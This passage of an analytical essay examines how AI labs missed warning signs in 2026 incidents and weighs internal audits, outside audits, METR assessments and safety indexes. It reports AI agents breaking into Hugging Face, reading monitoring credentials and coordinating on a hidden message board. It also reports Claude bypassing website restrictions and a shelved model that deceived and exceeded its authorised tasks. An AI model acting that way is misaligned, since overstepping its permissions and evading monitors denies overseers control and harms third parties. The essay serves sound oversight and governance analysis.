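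The staff on call investigated the alert and correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but they misjudged how much it mattered.

OpenAI's judgement of its own response is unclear. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, says "should have", which accepts blame. The post also lists weaknesses in how the company handled early warnings among the causes of the incident.

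### Why nobody stopped the tests

Haste is one possible explanation. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that an intruder had taken control of an internal service, before the people in charge understood what had happened. This fits David Robinson's complaint about rushing. Competition also affects how fast labs work. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was creating training tasks for its models faster than it could check them.

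But OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone kept the June test running to meet a deadline. The staff on call may have thought the agents were still safely contained. Hurry also does little to explain why the July leaders didn't know about the message board, since telling them would have taken only a minute.

Unclear responsibility better explains why the warnings were missed. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. The team in May may have seen an odd habit of the models, the staff on call in June a noisy test, and the responders in July a software vulnerability. Each group would then have had reason to think the problem was minor or someone else's responsibility, and little reason to tell the others.

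This is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy than to the normalisation of deviance. The staff in May and the staff in June may both have been seeing the behaviour for the first time, so they may have missed the danger because each group saw only a piece of it, not because they had grown used to it.

OpenAI emphasizes the technical gap more. Before the incident, it already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That alert would have come at least nine days before the actual one on 19 July, and acting on it at once would probably have prevented the break-in.

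That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned about this incident, and a monitor will naturally do well on the case its designers studied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A lab can't assume its monitors will keep working when the models they watch are this capable.

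Better monitoring would have produced another alert, but OpenAI had already received one on 27 June and failed to respond adequately. Monitoring could have greatly shortened the 11-day delay, but it would have shortened the other two delays only if staff had taken the new alerts more seriously than the earlier one. In the Hugging Face incident, scanning the company's own practices would probably have helped more than scanning the models again, at least until 8 July.

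The explanations can all be partly right. A company in a hurry is less likely to sort out who is responsible for what, or to extend its monitors to every test. Internal investigators could work out how much each explanation contributed by asking the May team whom they told, reading the notes from 27 June to see why the staff let the test continue, and finding out who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals. The outside investigators could not settle the matter because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

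The law may not require labs to provide answers either. The Next Web points out that the European duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. After an incident with such a model, learning what went wrong depends more on the lab's own willingness to investigate.

### What OpenAI changed

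OpenAI responded with much more monitoring. It now requires monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use software tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this takes extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing being monitored, not of OpenAI's total. If the monitored work made up half of the total, the overall increase would be 10 per cent. OpenAI has not said what the real share is.

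The changes to how people respond cost far less and may matter more. OpenAI promised rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must then take part, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. These rules address the failures of May, June and July quite directly, but they take up less than two of the technical report's 37 pages. Page counts are a crude measure, but OpenAI also gave a price for the monitoring and no cost or end date for the review of its own processes.

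The best of the new rules is that OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. On the night before *Challenger* flew, Thiokol's engineers likewise had to prove that launching was unsafe.

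The rule might still have failed on 27 June, because it covers only the most severe alerts and someone has to decide which ones those are. A lab that classed the June alert as routine could have ignored the 30-minute limit. But the rule would be easy to audit. An auditor could list the severe alerts from the past three months and check whether the activity stopped within 30 minutes. The auditor could also read a sample of the alerts that staff had classed as less severe.

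OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. In August, it announced the first pause, a two-week suspension of some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Both the break-in and evidence from outward scanning contributed to this pause. On 7 August, the unreleased Astra model had done so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described it in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November account of its safety measures. Similar behaviour in May and June had not stopped the work, so the pause suggests that the company had learned to act on this kind of warning. The incident is also evidence that the company's models could still get past its controls two months after the break-in.

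By November, OpenAI had a central system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But most of the 23 days between the June alert and containment passed because nobody gave such an order. OpenAI has also started to require a review before its staff can use a research model, and another before release. These reviews give someone a set time to ask what has gone wrong so far. They will help only if the reviewer hears about events like the one in May, so the team that sees something odd needs a place to record it.

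Outsiders disagreed about what the August pause meant. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said the effort looked legitimate, but that its length and strength would depend partly on market pressure. Freedman's point also applies to the new rules, because a 30-minute limit is harder to respect a week before a major launch than a month after a public embarrassment.

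### Anthropic's longer delays

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during hacking tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models reached those systems without breaking out of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

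The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test), but it missed some. In August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

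Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, far longer than OpenAI took to find its own. Anthropic's incidents were less alarming. In each, one copy of Claude was working alone on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide what it had done. But the company began looking only because a competitor had disclosed a break-in, and it found the fourth case only because it was preparing for an outside review.

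More monitoring would have helped. Anthropic watched some of its riskiest tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A review of its own arrangements could have revealed that gap sooner. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide push to improve security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later admitted that this work had missed tests of its models, especially those that partners ran. Since many people were already assigned to the work, a larger budget might not have closed the gap. An auditor with a list of every place where Claude runs could have asked who was watching each one.

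Someone also needed to check that the partner's test environment was closed. Anthropic now asks for this check before every test. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing firm Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. The congressman had first asked this in August, and Anthropic had not answered. An answer would help show whether the company missed the signs or had nobody looking for them.

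Anthropic has been more open about another human failure. Its automated checks flagged faulty training tasks, including some that taught models to cheat, and in some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. A more sensitive detector would not fix this and might make it worse, since people who see more flags may dismiss them faster.

A lab can look for this kind of mistake with little work by having someone else re-examine a random sample of dismissed warnings. If one dismissal in ten is wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰). This might have worked at OpenAI, where a second review of the 27 June decision within a week would have come before the service broke down. A new reviewer might have asked why agents in separate tests were communicating with each other.

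In another case, an outsider told Anthropic in April that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. But the access had been open for several weeks. Outward scanning was the weaker part here, since better security monitoring might have ended the access weeks earlier, while escalation rules would have saved at most an hour or so.

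The same is probably true of the incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). The report describes Claude taking actions it should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form and got around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and rated the behaviour as much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It then cut off live web access for its internal tests (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). The disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

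In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Those two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, and the remedy depends on which took longer. Anthropic mostly needs better monitoring of its models if it was slow to find the tip, but it needs to examine its own decision-making if it found the tip early and spent weeks deciding what to do. Labs could show where such delays occur by publishing three dates for every incident: when it happened, when someone first noticed it, and when the company acted.

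### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI's outward scanning worked much better with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

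In this case, testers found a problem before any customer could use the model, and the company abandoned a planned launch because of it. This is the strongest evidence from 2026 for spending on model tests. More inward scanning wasn't needed to find the problem, and it is hard to see how it would have improved the decision.

The decision is weaker evidence about how OpenAI will behave in an ordinary year. It came a month after the company published its account of the break-in, when state attorneys general were asking questions and a second careless release would have been very damaging. In June, the company also had correct information about its models but let the test continue. It acted differently in September, perhaps because the rules or the people had changed, or simply because of the publicity.

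A director could ask whether GPT-6.1 Astra had failed a written threshold that no executive could waive, or whether someone on the safety team had won an argument. A written threshold would still be in place for the next model, but a persuasive colleague might have left by then. Jain works in an area with high turnover; Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, for example, had left by August.

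## What auditors and outside assessors can see inside a lab

A director who wants to know whether a written threshold or a persuasive colleague stopped GPT-6.1 Astra has to send someone to find out. The safety team and the executives are a poor choice because they probably all took part in the decision. Internal auditors could investigate, since they work for the company but report to its board. Outside assessors could too, and the public would trust them more, but they see only what the lab agrees to show them.

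### Auditors on the payroll

Gomez and colleagues describe an internal audit unit led by a chief audit executive who reports its findings directly to the board, so the managers under review cannot suppress them. The auditors may consult any record, system or employee they need. They stay outside the product and safety teams, and their incentives don't depend on product launches. The European code of practice gives labs a reason to create such a unit, because companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage severe risks, and the results must reach the board.

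The auditors start by reading the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework. They list the risks, rate each one by how likely and how harmful it is, and trace the steps by which it could cause damage. They could audit any safeguard along the way. The chief audit executive then proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. For each safeguard, the auditors ask whether the company designed it well and whether it works in practice. In the invented lab where three teams started using a model early, they would find that the rule against early use was well designed but didn't work in practice. The auditors report such failures to managers and the board, and check later that someone has fixed them.

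Such a unit could easily end up focusing mostly on external threats. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan contains three audits totalling 280 days. Two cover hacking tests and safety classifiers, and the third covers the company's response to incidents. None covers how the company decides to release a model. The plan is only an illustration, but its method favours the risks that score highest. On the sample list of risks, weapons and stolen models score nearly twice as high as staff misusing an unreleased model, and drifting norms do not appear.

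A lab can staff its internal audit unit with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know how the work is done in practice, and the lab doesn't have to share secrets with outsiders. But an engineer who moves over from the safety team may end up auditing a control they designed. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists for particular audits. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audits in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

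Auditors' conclusions are limited by the evidence they can get. Organisation charts and written policies show what the company intends. To find out what people actually do, auditors need interviews, incident records and internal messages. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that people had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

The paper also acknowledges weaknesses in internal audit. Auditors who study only governance can approve a company's committees while its technical controls fail. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but hackers broke in through a known software flaw that it had not fixed. Frequent audits also take time from the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Outsiders may doubt a company's assessment of itself, and real independence is hard to achieve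 in a fast-moving company run by its founders. The paper compares audit designs but reports no results from a lab that tried one, so the case for internal audit rests on experience in banks and other industries.

### Four levels of outside audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that internal auditors are not enough on their own, because they are not independent enough to convince outsiders. They propose that separate organisations with access to confidential information verify a lab's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a lab's public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while its staff use a stronger model with broader permissions.

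The proposal has four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an audit entitles people to be.

| Level | Time and access to the organisation | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; company statements, some interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
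| 2, moderate | Months; decision records, escalation logs, interviews across departments | Sloppy work and broken rules in the areas they examine | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; any decision, and internal messages about safety | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

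Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for a lab's own conduct, because a level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. The hypothetical lab with the early starts could pass a level 1 audit if its documents were in order.

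Level 2 auditors would judge safety culture by reading release checklists and decision records, then asking staff in several departments how decisions really get made. If the interviews revealed a habit of cutting corners in one area, the auditors would examine the technical controls there more closely. Only level 3 includes a full assessment of culture across departments, and there auditors can also follow major decisions as they happen. A lab that met the near-term goal would therefore get a useful but partial look at its culture. The method is closer to Vaughan's idea of watching an organisation at work than to a staff questionnaire, and it depends heavily on the interviewer's skill.

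Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI companies and would gain work if the idea caught on. But others are academics, and much of the paper is about how audits fail.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to the most capable model it had in-house, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also shared confidential information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential details it could reveal, and then published a joint report. Because METR assessed companies instead of a new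 model, it could repeat the exercise on a schedule without waiting for a release. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small operation without human permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

Most of the assessment concerned the models. According to the page references in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for supporters, it has 11 pages on what the agents could do, 12 on whether they would attempt harm, and 9 on monitoring and safeguards. Even those nine pages are largely about whether software would catch a misbehaving agent. For example, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The exercise was useful, but it doesn't show who reads the alerts or whether an alert could delay a launch. The evidence METR lists in the summary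 includes no staff surveys or internal complaints.

METR is unusually open about the terms it accepted. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information, so a company with something to hide could have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed the removals only when it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

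METR does criticise the companies it works with. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report which argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. However, Anthropic had invited a review of a written argument. To criticise how managers treat their staff, an assessor would first need the lab's permission to investigate.

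### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much assessors depend on that permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set 26 June to 13 July as the period they would examine, which excluded the first sighting of the agents' message board in May. Nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later.

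The agreement listed seven questions, all about the agents and the test they were taking. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how OpenAI handled its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. So although the security alert of 27 June fell within the period, the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff had let the test continue. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. Yet most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings still comes from OpenAI's report.

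The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems or run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from their report, apart from a general account of its terms. It limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and they made some changes. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

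The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and the investigators started with about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps in their early drafts, the company invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300. Outside assessors can apparently get better access by writing down exactly what they haven't seen. They also need plenty of computing power. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits for the company's models in those six days. That alone would use up much of the budget that Brundage and colleagues suggest for a level 1 audit, so the suggested budget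 may be too low for an investigation on this scale.

### Grading labs from outside

The Future of Life Institute can grade companies without their permission because it relies mainly on public evidence. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, including survey answers from the five companies that replied. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

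Three of the four indicators in that area concern whistleblowing. They cover whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The last indicator keeps a company from getting too much credit for a well-written policy. For example, the Future of Life Institute considers the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but says the company has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent.

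Reading only a company's own text can mislead graders, as in the case of xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's framework 75 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up, based on two sentences about anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. They gave it 50 per cent for risk culture, partly because it mentioned employee surveys. But the survey asks staff to forecast progress in AI and has nothing to do with how safely the company works. The institute's panel, which also considered the company's structure and record, failed xAI on governance. The two assessments cover different things at different dates, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the first would get a very different impression of the company.

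The index has weaknesses. The seven experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they all agreed on a B or some gave an A and others a D. Not answering the survey may also lower a company's grade. The four companies that didn't answer have four of the five lowest grades for governance. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator, in a different area, records whether companies endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

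eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use. The same applies to conduct. A panel working mostly from public evidence can notice a missing whistleblower policy, but not that evaluators now get much less time with each model.

### The case against audits

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made the best-known case against relying on audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls because the work is hard to judge from outside. The organisation then learns to produce what auditors can check, such as logs, minutes and signatures. Sometimes the paperwork stops reflecting the work, or people spend their days proving that they are careful. Either way, the audit can reassure everyone without making anything safer. This could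 easily happen at an AI lab, since a team can keep perfect records of a test that it rushed.

Brundage and colleagues share the worry. They want auditors to choose their own criteria, change direction when they find something odd, and repeat a sample of the company's tests. They also propose a nonprofit body to inspect the auditors under government-approved standards. Repeating tests is a good answer to Power, because paperwork cannot change the results. It works less well for checking a lab's own conduct, because an auditor cannot repeat a past event, such as a meeting where managers decided to shorten a test. The auditor could instead interview the attendees separately and compare their accounts.

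Another objection is that auditors go easy on the companies they depend on. Financial auditors failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame this kind of failure partly on auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. They would forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, make auditors disclose financial ties, and require a gap before anyone moves between a lab and its auditor. These rules address money, but METR took no payment from OpenAI and still acknowledged that its need for good relations had affected some of its decisions. A legal duty would help more with that, because a lab cannot quietly leave an audit that the law requires. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

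Labs also reasonably fear for their secrets, since an auditor who knows the defences of several labs would be an excellent target for spies. But Gomez and colleagues rate organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents as fairly low risks, and the models themselves as the highest. Interviews and incident records fall in between, because they reveal weaknesses and can embarrass the company. A lab can let auditors read such records on its own premises and computers without taking copies. Security is therefore a strong reason to keep auditors away from a model's files, but a much weaker reason to keep them away from staff.

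The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Auditors of frontier AI need to understand the technology, and many people who understand it own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and graduate students to help. The shortage should matter less for scanning internal practices, because experienced auditors from banks or nuclear power already know how to trace a decision and interview a nervous employee. They would still need a technical colleague to notice when an engineer's answer makes no sense.

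### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

Even inspectors with legal powers and expertise can miss a decline. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to contain the high-pressure cooling water.

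The corrosion had gone on for years, even though government inspectors worked at the plant full-time. Acid had built up on the lid, and a photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured streaks running down it. Rust also clogged the filters of the air monitors, so staff had to change them unusually often. People largely treated these signs as separate maintenance problems.

In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked operators of similar reactors to look for cracks around the lid, and wanted the most vulnerable plants checked by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its planned spring shutdown. The commission's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until the middle of February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision.

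The case supports much of what critics say about audits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the inspections had given the commission an inaccurate picture of the plant, and that the commission had no direct way to assess safety culture. FirstEnergy's own investigation concluded that the plant had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy regulators. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had given the commission false information, and agreed to pay $28 million. A level 2 auditor, who assumes that the company is not lying, might also have believed the false information.

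But Davis-Besse is a better argument for changing inspections than for abandoning them. Workers found the hole during a shutdown for an inspection the commission had demanded, after years in which nobody had properly cleaned and examined the whole lid. The earlier clues were all at the plant, and an auditor could have followed them by asking where the rust in the filters came from and insisting on an answer. In 2006 the commission revised its oversight of nuclear plants so that inspectors took more account of safety culture.
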